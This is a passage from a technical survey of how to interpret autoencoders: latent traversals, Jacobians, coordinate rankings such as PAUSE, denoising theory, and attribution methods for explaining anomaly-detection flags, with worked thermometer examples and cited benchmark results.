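*Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) set the ends of each traversal at 1.5 times the coordinate's lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images. A range of −3 to 3 is a natural choice for a VAE, since the prior is usually a standard normal distribution. But some coordinates of the study's VAEs had a standard deviation far below 1, so real codes would have covered only a small part of that range.

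The other coordinates also need values. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025), which compresses simulations of a fluid flow, describes either keeping their values from the example or setting them to zero. The choice matters when coordinates interact. If an output feature is $z_1 z_2$, raising $z_1$ increases it when $z_2 = 1$, decreases it when $z_2 = -1$ and leaves it unchanged when $z_2 = 0$.

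### The decoder's Jacobian

The local version of a traversal is a column of the decoder's Jacobian $J_g(z)$. Column $j$ lists how fast each output feature changes as coordinate $j$ increases. Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, estimate it by adding a small number $\epsilon$ to coordinate $j$ and decoding again:

$$\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z_j} \approx \frac{g(z + \epsilon\, e_j) - g(z)}{\epsilon},$$

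where $e_j$ is 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The whole matrix takes $k + 1$ runs of the decoder. If the outputs are pixels, each column is itself an image.

Adding up the column along a traversal gives the total change in the output between its two ends. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses this change to summarise a coordinate in one picture, which is the output with the coordinate at 4 minus the output with it at −4, keeping all other coordinates at zero.

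In PCA the Jacobian is the same at every code, so one column describes a coordinate's effect everywhere. *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024) warns that this does not hold for nonlinear decoders. Rhodes and Lee describe a possible failure in which a coordinate controls one factor in one region of the code space and a different factor elsewhere.

VAEs have some protection against arbitrary mixing because their encoders add noise to the code during training. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) shows that this noise pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian towards right angles. However, columns at right angles can still involve the same features, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Rhodes and Lee point out that the code can still rotate when two directions affect the output equally strongly. In their example, images of three identical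 dots, this pressure does not favour giving each dot its own coordinates.

### When a traversal misleads

A decoder learns to handle only codes like those its encoder produces. *From Points to Spheres* (2025) added between 0.1 and 15 to eight of the 128 coordinates of a plain autoencoder's code. Small changes barely affected the decoded picture, while large ones degraded it or turned it black. The black pictures reflect how the decoder extrapolates and reveal little about what the coordinates encode.

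Changing one coordinate of a code can give a code that no input has, even when the new value is within that coordinate's usual range. Suppose an encoder stores an angle as a point on a circle, $z = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The angle 0 has the code (1, 0). Changing the first coordinate to 0 gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle. Zero is an ordinary value for either coordinate, but no input has this code.

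A straight path between two real codes can also pass through such gaps. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE on points from a double helix. When they decoded a straight path between two codes, the output jumped from one strand to the other twice. A path chosen to stay near the data avoided the jumps.

Some coordinates have no effect on the output. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025), traversals of one whole block of the code produced no noticeable change in the images. This is common in VAEs, because the penalty on the code can make the training loss lower when a coordinate is unused. Seeing no change in a traversal from a single starting point is weak evidence that a coordinate is unused, since its effect may depend on another coordinate. For example, if the output depends on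 $z_1$ only through the product $z_1z_2$, changing $z_1$ has no effect when $z_2 = 0$.

Even accurate traversals may not help people understand a decoder. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, compared three decoders with five coordinates each: one built from the true factors, one from a VAE and one from a plain autoencoder. In one task, people moved sliders for all five coordinates until the output matched a target. In the other, they looked at traversals or sample outputs for one coordinate and judged whether its value in a new example was low, medium or high. Each combination of task and dataset had 15 participants.

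With the sliders, scores differed clearly between decoders. On images of simple shapes, people matched 75% of the targets using the true factors, 51% using the VAE and 15% using the plain autoencoder. On curves made by adding a line and a sine wave, the figures were 83%, 63% and 34%. In the single-coordinate task, there were no significant differences, and on the curves people who saw sample outputs scored higher with the plain autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%).

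Participants who thought aloud said they had matched pictures without trying to work out what the coordinate meant. Ross and colleagues also designed the single-coordinate task to have several weaknesses, including little feedback, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of viewing coordinates separately. It is still a good reason to let people move several coordinates together.

### Decoding and encoding again

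Judging traversals by eye is slow and subjective. Leeb and colleagues use the encoder as a measuring instrument instead. They decode a code and encode the output again, which gives $\rho(z) = f(g(z))$. To test coordinate $j$, they draw a code $z$ at random, make a copy $z^{(j)}$ in which coordinate $j$ has a new random value, and pass both through this loop. The response of coordinate $k$ is

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\rho_k(z^{(j)}) - \rho_k(z)\big)^2\Big].$$

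The squared difference between two independent standard normal values averages 2, so the factor of one half makes $M_{jj}$ close to 1 if the encoder fully recovers the change. $M_{jj}$ is 0 if the encoder detects no change in the output. An off-diagonal entry is large when changing coordinate $j$ alters the output in a way that the encoder records in coordinate $k$.

They applied this to beta-VAEs trained on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with known factors. In a model with 24 coordinates and $\beta = 4$, the diagonal entries fell into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1, so the decoder used some coordinates and ignored the rest. They then used the labels to restrict the changes to those corresponding to a single factor. Only coordinates 16 and 22 affected the floor colour, and the codes formed ten clusters in those two coordinates, one for each colour. Traversing either coordinate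 alone would have shown only part of this arrangement.

Coordinates 4 and 20 both predicted the object's size well. Changing coordinate 20 altered the size and also produced a response in coordinate 4, but changing coordinate 4 produced none in coordinate 20. Leeb and colleagues conclude that coordinate 20 controls size and that coordinate 4, which affects shape, is only correlated with it. A method that uses only the encoder's codes can't make this distinction.

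A causal disentanglement score summarises the labelled test and is 1 when each coordinate affects only one factor. The table compares it with DCI disentanglement, which relies on predicting the factors from the code.

| $\beta$ | Causal score, 12 coordinates | DCI, 12 coordinates | Causal score, 24 coordinates | DCI, 24 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
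| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Both scores rise with $\beta$. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI is lower because it penalises harmless correlations like the one between coordinate 4 and size. That may be right, but the causal score's formula also gives a perfect score to a code that keeps one factor and discards the others. On a set of simple rendered images of a robot arm, the model with $\beta = 8$ scored a perfect 1 on the causal score and only 0.13 on DCI. It had probably discarded most of the factors, since the model with $\beta = 4$ had already shrunk to two active coordinates.

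The unlabelled matrix $M$ also can't show whether coordinates have separate meanings. In a fully trained linear autoencoder, encoding exactly undoes decoding, so $\rho(z) = z$ for every code. Each coordinate then responds only to itself, no matter how much it mixes the underlying factors. The matrix is most useful for finding unused coordinates and pairs that work together.

### Why the encoder and decoder give different answers

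It is tempting to assume that the features a coordinate moves are the features that set it. A linear example shows that this can be badly wrong. Let $x_1$ be the outdoor temperature and $x_2$ the power a building uses for cooling, both measured from their averages. Cooling rises by 5 kilowatts per degree, plus some variation of its own. An autoencoder could store the temperature and the cooling that temperature does not explain:

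$$z_1 = x_1, \quad z_2 = x_2 - 5x_1; \qquad \hat{x}_1 = z_1, \quad \hat{x}_2 = 5z_1 + z_2.$$

| Coordinate | Encoder's weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Decoder's effect on $\hat{x}_1$ and $\hat{x}_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 5 |
| $z_2$ | −5 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Traversing $z_1$ changes the cooling power five times as much as it changes the temperature, though the encoder does not use cooling power to compute $z_1$. Traversing $z_2$ changes only the cooling power, so an observer might label it "cooling", yet the encoder gives temperature five times the weight of cooling power in computing $z_2$.

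The encoder and decoder can give different lists of features for the same coordinate because their matrices are inverses of each other. A coordinate's encoder weights match its decoder effects only if the inverse is also the transpose, apart from scaling. The L2 penalty on linear autoencoders makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, so in that case both list the same features in the same proportions. In general, a biologist has to examine the encoder to find the genes that determine a coordinate, and the decoder to find the genes whose predicted activity changes with it.

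### Ranking the coordinates

When there are hundreds of coordinates, it helps to know which ones to examine first. PCA sorts its components by the variance they explain, but Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020) note in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities* that autoencoder coordinates come in no particular order and differ between training runs.

*PAUSE* (Janizek, Spiro and colleagues, 2023) ranks code coordinates by how much each one reduces the reconstruction error. It applies Integrated Gradients to the error as a function of the code, $\ell(z) = \|x - g(z)\|^2$. The code coordinates replace the input features, and a reference code $r$, such as all zeros or the average code, replaces the reference input.

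Economists call this calculation the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players who can join a game gradually. By completeness, the scores sum to $\ell(z) - \ell(r)$. A coordinate that reduces the error has a negative score. Averaging the scores over the dataset gives the ranking.

In the cooling example, a day with $x = (1, 7)$ has the code (1, 2). Relative to the reference (0, 0), the error falls from $1^2 + 7^2 = 50$ to 0, and the scores are −36 for $z_1$ and −14 for $z_2$. The temperature coordinate $z_1$ therefore accounts for most of the reduction, mainly through its effect on cooling.

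Janizek and colleagues expect every score to have the same sign, reasoning that extra information should never increase the error. Single records can violate this. A day with $x = (1, 3)$ has the code (1, −2) and the scores −16 and +6. The second score is positive because $z_2$ lowers the predicted cooling when the prediction still has to rise from 0 to 3. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the score of $z_2$ averages to minus the variance of $z_2$ over many days, which has the expected sign.

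Rescaling a coordinate does not change its score, provided the reference changes with it. This is an advantage over the label-free attributions of the encoder. But mixing coordinates changes the scores. If the code were $(x_1, x_2)$, the day with $x = (1, 7)$ would have scores of −1 and −49. The ranking therefore describes the coordinates of one trained network.

Janizek and colleagues tested the method mainly on VAEs in which each coordinate can only use genes from one known biological pathway. They used two benchmarks:

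- In the impute benchmark, they replaced coordinates with a constant, most important first, and measured how quickly the reconstruction error rose.
- In the retrain benchmark, they trained new networks with only the top-ranked pathways and measured how quickly the error fell as they added more.

The main tests used three single-cell datasets with 129 to 341 pathways, each split at random into training and test cells ten times. PAUSE beat all four alternatives on both benchmarks, with a corrected $p$-value of 0.008. The test statistic was zero, which means PAUSE did better on every split. Three further datasets gave the same result.

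The four alternatives to PAUSE order the coordinates in different ways. The first uses the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for a coordinate and the prior. This measures how much information the coordinate carries, regardless of how much the decoder uses it, and is available only for VAEs. It did quite well on an ordinary VAE without pathways, though PAUSE did better. The second uses the variance parameter that the VAE learns for each coordinate. The third uses the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the experimental treatment from the coordinate, which requires labels. The fourth is a random order.

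In a separate test on networks with linear decoders, PAUSE also beat a ranking by the size of the decoder's weights. Those weights are unreliable on their own because they depend on the arbitrary scale of each coordinate.

The impute benchmark favours PAUSE because PAUSE computes almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The retrain benchmark is more independent, so the agreement between the two benchmarks is fairly convincing evidence that PAUSE finds the coordinates that matter for reconstruction. Computing the scores took about 23 seconds for a network that took 13 minutes to train.

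The pathways that matter most for reconstruction may not be the ones a biologist is looking for. In intestinal cells from mice with a parasite, the classifier's top ten pathways included one for presenting antigens to the immune system. PAUSE's top ten did not, because that pathway explains little of the total variation. Janizek and colleagues recommend using both rankings when labels are available.

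They also combined the decoder ranking with encoder attributions on brain samples from Alzheimer's studies. The top coordinate belonged to the pathway mitochondria use to produce energy, and four of the 20 genes that most influenced it encode parts of the protein assembly Complex I. Reducing the activity of 13 matching genes in worms that produce a toxic Alzheimer's protein delayed their paralysis. This experiment supports a role for Complex I, but it is weaker evidence for the ranking because it did not test genes from low-ranked pathways.

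### From the input to its reconstruction

Many of these difficulties disappear if we skip the code and study the whole map $F(x) = g(f(x))$. By the chain rule, its Jacobian is the product of the two parts:

$$J_F(x) = J_g(f(x))\, J_f(x).$$

The entry in row $i$, column $l$ measures how much reconstructed feature $i$ changes when input feature $l$ changes. If the code changes and the decoder undoes that change, the matrix stays the same because $F$ does.

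In the cooling example, the product is the identity matrix. Raising the temperature by one degree raises $z_1$ by 1, which adds 5 to the reconstructed cooling, and lowers $z_2$ by 5, which subtracts 5. The reconstructed cooling therefore does not change, which a reader would not expect from looking at the encoder or the decoder alone.

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, point out that the rank of the product cannot exceed the number of code coordinates. For the two thermometers with $z = a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$, both rows of the product are $(a, 1-a)$, so its rank is 1. The product does not depend on the arbitrary choice of code, but it still depends on $a$ because networks remain free to treat unfamiliar inputs in different ways.

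Fumero and colleagues also study the loop that Leeb and colleagues used, which decodes a code and encodes the result. They repeat it until the code stops changing, then decode the final code. Expressing the codes in different coordinates would change the final codes but not the decoded outputs. Among 30 autoencoders trained on three image datasets, those whose codes had 2 to 16 coordinates tended to settle on outputs that closely resembled single training images. This method can be used to inspect a trained network without choosing a coordinate, but it does not measure how much each input feature contributes.

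### What denoising determines

For one kind of autoencoder, theory says what the composite map should be. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, consider a denoising autoencoder trained with squared error and normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $p(x)$ is the density of the data, the best possible reconstruction for small noise is

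$$F(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2),$$

where the last term shrinks faster than $\sigma^2$. The reconstruction minus the input is thus proportional to the gradient of the log density, known as the score, which points in the direction where data become more common most quickly.

The network receives a noisy input and must estimate the clean one. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of all clean inputs that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by their probability given that input. If more data lie on one side of the noisy input, the average moves toward that side.

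For data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$, the score is $-x/v$, so the formula gives $F(x) \approx (1 - \sigma^2/v)\,x$. The exact answer is $F(x) = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}\,x$. With $v = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the two factors are 0.9900 and 0.9901. Tweedie's formula replaces $p$ with the density of the noisy data and is exact at any noise level, as *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) explains.

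The exact version also covers the thermometers, whose clean readings lie on a line and so have no ordinary density in the plane. As the previous section showed, denoising sets $a = 1/2$ for them, so every entry of the composite Jacobian is about one half. Denoising does not determine the code, since the network could store the average of the two readings or the cube of that average.

Alain and Bengio prove a similar result for a penalty on the squared entries of $J_F$, which has nearly the same effect as adding a little noise. In that case the composite Jacobian is

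$$J_F(x) \approx I + \sigma^2\, \nabla^2 \log p(x),$$

where $\nabla^2$ denotes the matrix of second derivatives. Along directions in which the data vary freely, the second derivatives are small and the network passes changes through. Across those directions the density falls off sharply and the network suppresses changes.

Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use a related identity that gives each entry a statistical meaning. For an ideal denoiser with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it becomes

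$$J_F(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x \mid \tilde{x}).$$

An input pixel strongly affects an output pixel if the two vary together among the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $\tilde{x}$. The influence is symmetric, so pixel 3 affects pixel 8 exactly as much as pixel 8 affects pixel 3.

Real networks only approximate this. The theorems assume unlimited data, perfect training and a network flexible enough to represent the ideal map. A narrow code violates the last assumption whenever the ideal Jacobian has a higher rank than the code allows. Graikos and colleagues note that trained Jacobians are not perfectly symmetric. They also compared three image generators that were trained on the same photographs and had almost the same denoising error. The better generators had Jacobians with larger eigenvalues, so they amplified some changes in the input more strongly.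 Networks with a similar loss on the same data can therefore differ in how their inputs influence their outputs.

Alain and Bengio tested their result on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. They trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units several times and showed the two most visually appealing results. The arrows from each input to its reconstruction pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral and almost vanished on it, as the theory predicts. They also vanished halfway between neighbouring arms, where the pulls from the two sides cancel. The reconstruction error there was close to zero, even though the data density was at a low point.

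## Which features made the model flag an input as anomalous

Engineers who use an autoencoder to detect anomalies usually train it on normal records only. They compute the reconstruction error $e(x)$ of each new record and flag the record if the error exceeds a threshold, assuming that a network trained to compress normal records will reconstruct other records poorly. They typically set the threshold from the distribution of the errors. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, flagged car warranty claims whose error lay more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile, which gave experts 114 of 15,000 claims to inspect. Each claim had 1,000 features, so the experts had little idea from the flag alone which ones to examine.

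### The error of each feature

The simplest explanation ranks the features by their squared errors $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, largest first. This needs no extra computation because the total error is the sum of these terms.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose the two thermometers report deviations from the usual temperature, and a record reads (3, 0). If the autoencoder reconstructs both readings as the code $z = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$, the errors are as follows.

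| $a$ | Reconstruction | Squared error of $x_1$ | Squared error of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 |

All three networks reconstruct normal records perfectly. With $a = 1$, the network copies the first reading to both outputs, so all of the error appears at the second sensor, even if the first one is broken. The ranking therefore depends on which sensor the encoder uses, and the sensor it ignores is ranked as the most anomalous.

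This can also happen when the data fully determine the weights. In the earlier example, two features have variances 4 and 1, and their top principal direction is (0.96, 0.29). A linear autoencoder with one code coordinate keeps that direction and loses the perpendicular one, (−0.29, 0.96). Every residual lies along the lost direction, so feature 2 gets 92% of the squared error in every record, whichever feature has the abnormal value.

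With more features, let $B$ be the matrix that projects an input onto the directions the network keeps, and let $Q = I - B$. A fault of size $\delta$ in feature $j$ of an otherwise perfectly reconstructed record gives feature $i$ the error

$$\delta^2\, Q_{ij}^2.$$

The faulty feature has the largest error only if $Q_{jj}$ is the largest entry of its column in absolute value. When a feature strongly influences the code, $Q_{jj}$ is small, because the network largely reproduces the faulty value. The fault then appears as reconstruction error in the other features that the code predicts from it.

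### Explaining the worst reconstructions

Antwarg and colleagues treat a large error as something that needs its own explanation. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the features by reconstruction error and keep the top ones that together make up a chosen share of the total. The experts' display used 80%.
2. For each feature $i$ that remains, treat its reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ as the output of the network. Use Kernel SHAP, a sampling approximation of Shapley values, to score how much the other input features contributed to it. A background set of 200 records supplies the reference values.
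3. Split the scores by sign. A feature contributes to the anomaly if it pushes $\hat{x}_i$ away from the true value $x_i$, and offsets the anomaly if it pulls $\hat{x}_i$ closer.
4. Show the highest-scoring features of both kinds next to each badly reconstructed feature.

In one example, a 30-year-old man receives a large prescription of painkillers. The rescaled amount is 1, but the network reconstructs it as 0.01. His age, his lack of any recorded disease and a prescription five days earlier pushed the reconstruction down, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident pushed the reconstruction up, so it offsets the anomaly. An inspector learns much more from this explanation than from being told only that the drug amount had a large error.

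To test the method, Antwarg and colleagues generated records in which $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$, then created anomalies by replacing $x_5$ with a random number. For example, in a record with $x_1 = 0.35$ and $x_2 = 0.24$, $x_5$ might change from 0.59 to 0.90. They built three autoencoders by hand. All three reconstruct normal records perfectly, but each computes a different one of the three features from the other two.

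| Feature the network computes | Its reconstruction | Its true input value | Features that explain the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$ | 0.59 | 0.90 | $x_1, x_2$ |
| $x_2 = x_5 - x_1$ | 0.55 | 0.24 | $x_1, x_5$ |
| $x_1 = x_5 - x_2$ | 0.66 | 0.35 | $x_2, x_5$ |

The error is 0.31 for every network, but it is in a different feature each time. Combining the badly reconstructed feature with the features that explain it gives the same set, $\{x_1, x_2, x_5\}$, for every network. The method found the expected features for all but seven of 5,000 anomalies, and it found them for those seven once the researchers enlarged the background set.

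Antwarg and colleagues count this as a correct explanation. It identifies the broken relationship but not which number was altered, because the three features have equal status in the set. For the thermometer record (3, 0), the method likewise returns both sensors.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Four of the experts who inspected the warranty claims said in interviews that the explanations helped them, especially with complicated claims, but the study had no comparison group. In another test, the researchers replaced the explanatory features of 400 anomalous credit card transactions with their averages. The mean error fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173, but it also fell to 0.0181 when they replaced randomly chosen features. The difference between the two results was statistically significant but small.

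### Shapley values for the total error

One can also skip the individual reconstructions and divide the total error $e(x)$ among the input features. For the thermometers with $a = 1$, the error is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, and for the record (3, 0) with reference $(t, t)$ the Shapley values are

$$a_1 = 9 - 3t, \qquad a_2 = 3t.$$

| Reference | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 |
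| (1, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 9 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores here. For other values of $a$, every score shrinks by the same factor, $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so the ranking depends on the reference and no longer on which network the training produced.

All four references are normal records with no error. If we choose (0, 0), we assume the room is at its usual temperature and the first sensor is wrong. If we choose (3, 3), we assume the room is 3 degrees warmer than usual and the second sensor missed it. The error depends only on the difference between the readings, so we can't use it to determine which assumption is true.

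Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, fills in absent features using the conditional rule from the first section instead of a fixed reference. He objects that Kernel SHAP assumes features are independent, whereas reconstruction error is useful for detecting anomalies only because features depend on one another. He can calculate the conditional averages exactly because a probabilistic version of PCA treats all the data as following a normal distribution.

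In the example with variances 4 and 1, suppose feature 1 has a fault of five standard deviations, giving the record (10, 0). The raw errors are 0.7 for feature 1 and 7.7 for feature 2, which wrongly suggests that feature 2 is faulty. Takeishi's method, leaving out a constant factor, gives 4.2 and 3.5, so the faulty feature scores slightly higher. If the thermometers always agree in normal data, the conditional rule splits the error for (3, 0) evenly between them.

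Takeishi tested the method on the specifications of cars sold in 2004, with 11 features and eight principal components. He replaced one feature of one car with the highest value in the test set, repeated this for every feature and car, and checked which feature scored highest. He then did the same with the lowest value.

| Replacement | Correct feature ranked first: raw error | Shapley | Correct feature in top three: raw error | Shapley |
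|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 31.6% | 48.4% | 60.5% | 80.1% |
| Lowest value | 27.1% | 48.4% | 47.1% | 71.0% |

In one case the altered feature was the car's weight, but engine size had the largest raw error. Shapley values did clearly better in this test, though their top-ranked feature was still wrong more than half the time. On ten standard anomaly datasets, where the true causes are unknown, Shapley values and raw errors were usually similar, with median correlations from 0.76 to 0.98.

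The conditional averages are hard to compute for a nonlinear autoencoder, and harder still for an anomaly, which by definition is unlike the data used to estimate them. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, therefore choose the absent values by optimisation. They define the value of a set of present features $S$ as the lowest error that can be reached near $x$ without changing those features:

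$$v(S) = \min_{y \text{ near } x,\; y_S = x_S} e(y).$$

If $v(S)$ is high, the features in $S$ are anomalous whatever values the other features take. In the record (3, 0), each reading can also occur in a normal record. If the search extends far enough to reach those normal records, $v$ is zero for each sensor alone and positive only for the two together, so each sensor gets half the error.

A separate search for each of the $2^n$ subsets would take too long, so the method runs one search with all features free and one with each feature fixed in turn, then averages the results to fill in the absent features of larger sets. This makes it practical for up to about 500 features. Takeishi and Kawahara say that locating an anomaly rigorously requires a causal or physical model of the system, and they call their own task the weaker one of interpretation.

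### Relevance propagation and the two roles of the input

Shapley methods run the network many times, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network once. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. In the basic version, each feeding unit's share depends on how much it contributed.

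Reconstruction error poses a problem for this method because each input feature affects it in two ways. It enters the encoder, and it is also the target that the reconstruction should match. The derivative of the error has a term for each role:

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i} = \underbrace{2(x_i - \hat{x}_i)}_{\text{as target}} \;-\; \underbrace{2\sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_j}{\partial x_i}}_{\text{as input}}.$$

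*Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues, 2023) treats the target as a constant. Each output unit's starting relevance is its squared error divided by the number of features, and the usual rules propagate this relevance back to the inputs.

For the record (3, 0) and the encoder with $a = 1$, the target terms are 0 and −6, and the input terms are 6 and 0. Treating the target as a constant removes the −6, which is the second sensor's only influence on the error. LRP then attributes the entire error to the first sensor, even though the raw errors attribute it to the second.

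Kobayashi and colleagues tested their rule on a database's activity logs by corrupting one feature of a normal record and checking whether the explanation ranked it highly. Raw errors worked well when they set the feature to zero or a random value, but poorly when they optimised the value to raise the other features' errors and not the feature's own. LRP and SHAP did well on all three kinds of corruption, and LRP was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than SHAP. The optimised corruption is a deliberate worst case for raw errors, though the formula with $Q_{ij}$ shows that less extreme versions can arise without an adversary.

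Their results on photographs of damaged objects are less convincing. Average precision at finding the damaged pixels was 0.328 for the better version of LRP and 0.298 for raw errors. But LRP scored higher on only five of the ten types of damage, and its higher overall average depended on misplaced transistors, where it scored 0.888 against 0.494. On the other nine types, raw errors did slightly better on average.

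### How much the reference matters in practice

*Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) compared explanation methods on fraud cases in which auditing experts had marked the suspicious features. The data came from a business simulation game that participants played in real accounting software. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal records and explained its scores for 86 fraud cases. They rated each explanation with a ROC score, which is 100 if every marked feature ranks above every unmarked one.

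| Reference | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest normal record | 56.0 | 54.9 |
| Average of the training data | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| All zeros | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| Optimised, after Takeishi and Kawahara | 88.6 | 90.8 |

The choice of reference changed SHAP's score by more than 30 points, while switching between SHAP and Integrated Gradients changed the score by less than five. Gradient times input, which needs only one backward pass and no explicit reference, scored 88.1. Scores varied by 11 to 17 points between fraud cases, so the difference between gradient times input and the best version of SHAP means little. Random numbers scored 22.7, well below the 50 expected from guessing, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measures.

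The nearest normal record gave poor results even though it is the most realistic of the references. One likely reason is that it shares many values with the flagged record, and any feature with the same value in both gets a score of zero. If the nearest normal record to (3, 0) is (3, 3), for example, the first sensor must score zero. Tritscher and colleagues point out that mixing values from two records can also create new anomalies.

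They also tested relevance propagation, which scored 65.3 with rules from earlier work that hold the target constant. Letting the gradient flow through the target as well raised the score to 88.0, although the relevances then no longer sum to the error. The higher score is a good reason to include both roles of the input, as the data fed to the model and as the target. It doesn't directly contradict the results of Kobayashi and colleagues, who used different rules and data and compared their method with SHAP and raw errors.

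Optimised references have the drawback that they can lower the anomaly score without removing the fault. Tritscher and colleagues showed this on a second model, an image network that detects faults in wire mesh. This model is not an autoencoder, and it flags an image when a student network fails to match the outputs of a teacher network. Optimised references raised the ROC score of Integrated Gradients from 64.1 to 96.2. But the reference images looked identical to the faulty ones, bent wires included, because the optimiser had made only tiny changes.

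Such a reference is adversarial, because the model treats it as normal even though it still shows the broken mesh. The attribution then explains only the difference between two pictures of the same broken mesh. The high score shows that the tiny changes were concentrated near the faults, which helps to find them, but it's unclear what we can learn from the attribution about how the model recognises a fault. An optimiser can also find adversarial references for an autoencoder if the autoencoder gives low errors to abnormal inputs.

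### Changing the input until the alarm stops

Some methods use the repaired input itself as the explanation. ARCANA, which *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies to faults in heating systems, assumes that a fault affects only a few features. It searches for a corrected input $x'$ that minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac12\,\|x' - g(f(x'))\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

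The first term is low when the network reconstructs the corrected input well, and the second favours corrections to few features. The three features with the largest corrections become the candidate causes.

*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also limits the number of signals it changes. For a sample from a machine with an unbalanced rotor, it changed two signals, while the methods it was compared with changed all of them. On industrial data, the changes turned off the alarm in 1,338 of 1,350 explanations.

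A short list of changes is easier to check than a score for every feature, but there may be more than one such list. The record (3, 0) can be repaired by changing one sensor, to give either (3, 3) or (0, 0), and both repairs remove the error. ARCANA's penalty is 3 units of change for either repair, and also for moving both sensors to 1.5, so the result can depend on where the search starts. The heating study starts from each feature's reconstruction error, which for the thermometers depends on $a$.

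The weight $\alpha$ also determines which anomalies get an explanation. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value used in the heating study, a correction lowers the total for the thermometer network with $a = 1$ only if the readings differ by more than 4, so (3, 0) would be left unchanged.

### Recent tests with known causes

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training an autoencoder on partly hidden inputs makes explanations more accurate. The data were sound recordings of an industrial wood planer, in which the anomalies were broken, stuck or uneven boards. A standard autoencoder learned to reconstruct whole spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. A masked autoencoder learned to fill in spectrograms with 30% of the area hidden in small patches. Both received complete spectrograms during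 anomaly detection.

Experts marked the seconds in which they could hear the anomaly in 46 recordings. The researchers compared the marked seconds with the peaks of six kinds of attribution map, using the F-score, which combines the share of peaks that were correct with the share of marked seconds that had a peak. The best map from the masked network scored 0.63 and the best from the standard network 0.55. These are the highest scores across the six methods and a range of thresholds, but the masked network also scored higher with every method. It detected anomalies slightly less well, with a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.864 over five training runs, compared with 0.885 for the standard network, but this gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

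Plain gradients gave the masked network its best F-score, but Elrashid and colleagues judged the network's raw error map the most reliable method overall. The error map may be reliable because a network trained to fill gaps from their surroundings is less able to copy an unusual sound to its output, so the error stays where the anomaly is.

They also support the error map with a second test, in which they replaced the highlighted parts of a recording with their reconstructions and measured how far the error fell. This test favours error maps, as the thermometer example shows. With $a = 1$, replacing the second reading of (3, 0) with its reconstruction gives (3, 3) and removes the error, while replacing the first changes nothing. The raw error map therefore passes this test perfectly even if the first sensor is the broken one. The comparison with the experts' marks doesn't have this weakness.

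More outside knowledge can make the answers much more precise. In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) simulated attacks on Purdue University's research reactor in which an intruder hides an emergency shutdown by replaying earlier sensor readings. They falsified between one and six of nine signals for 100 seconds. An autoencoder processed the signals in ten-second windows, and whenever its error was too high, they used Shapley values to divide the error among the signals.

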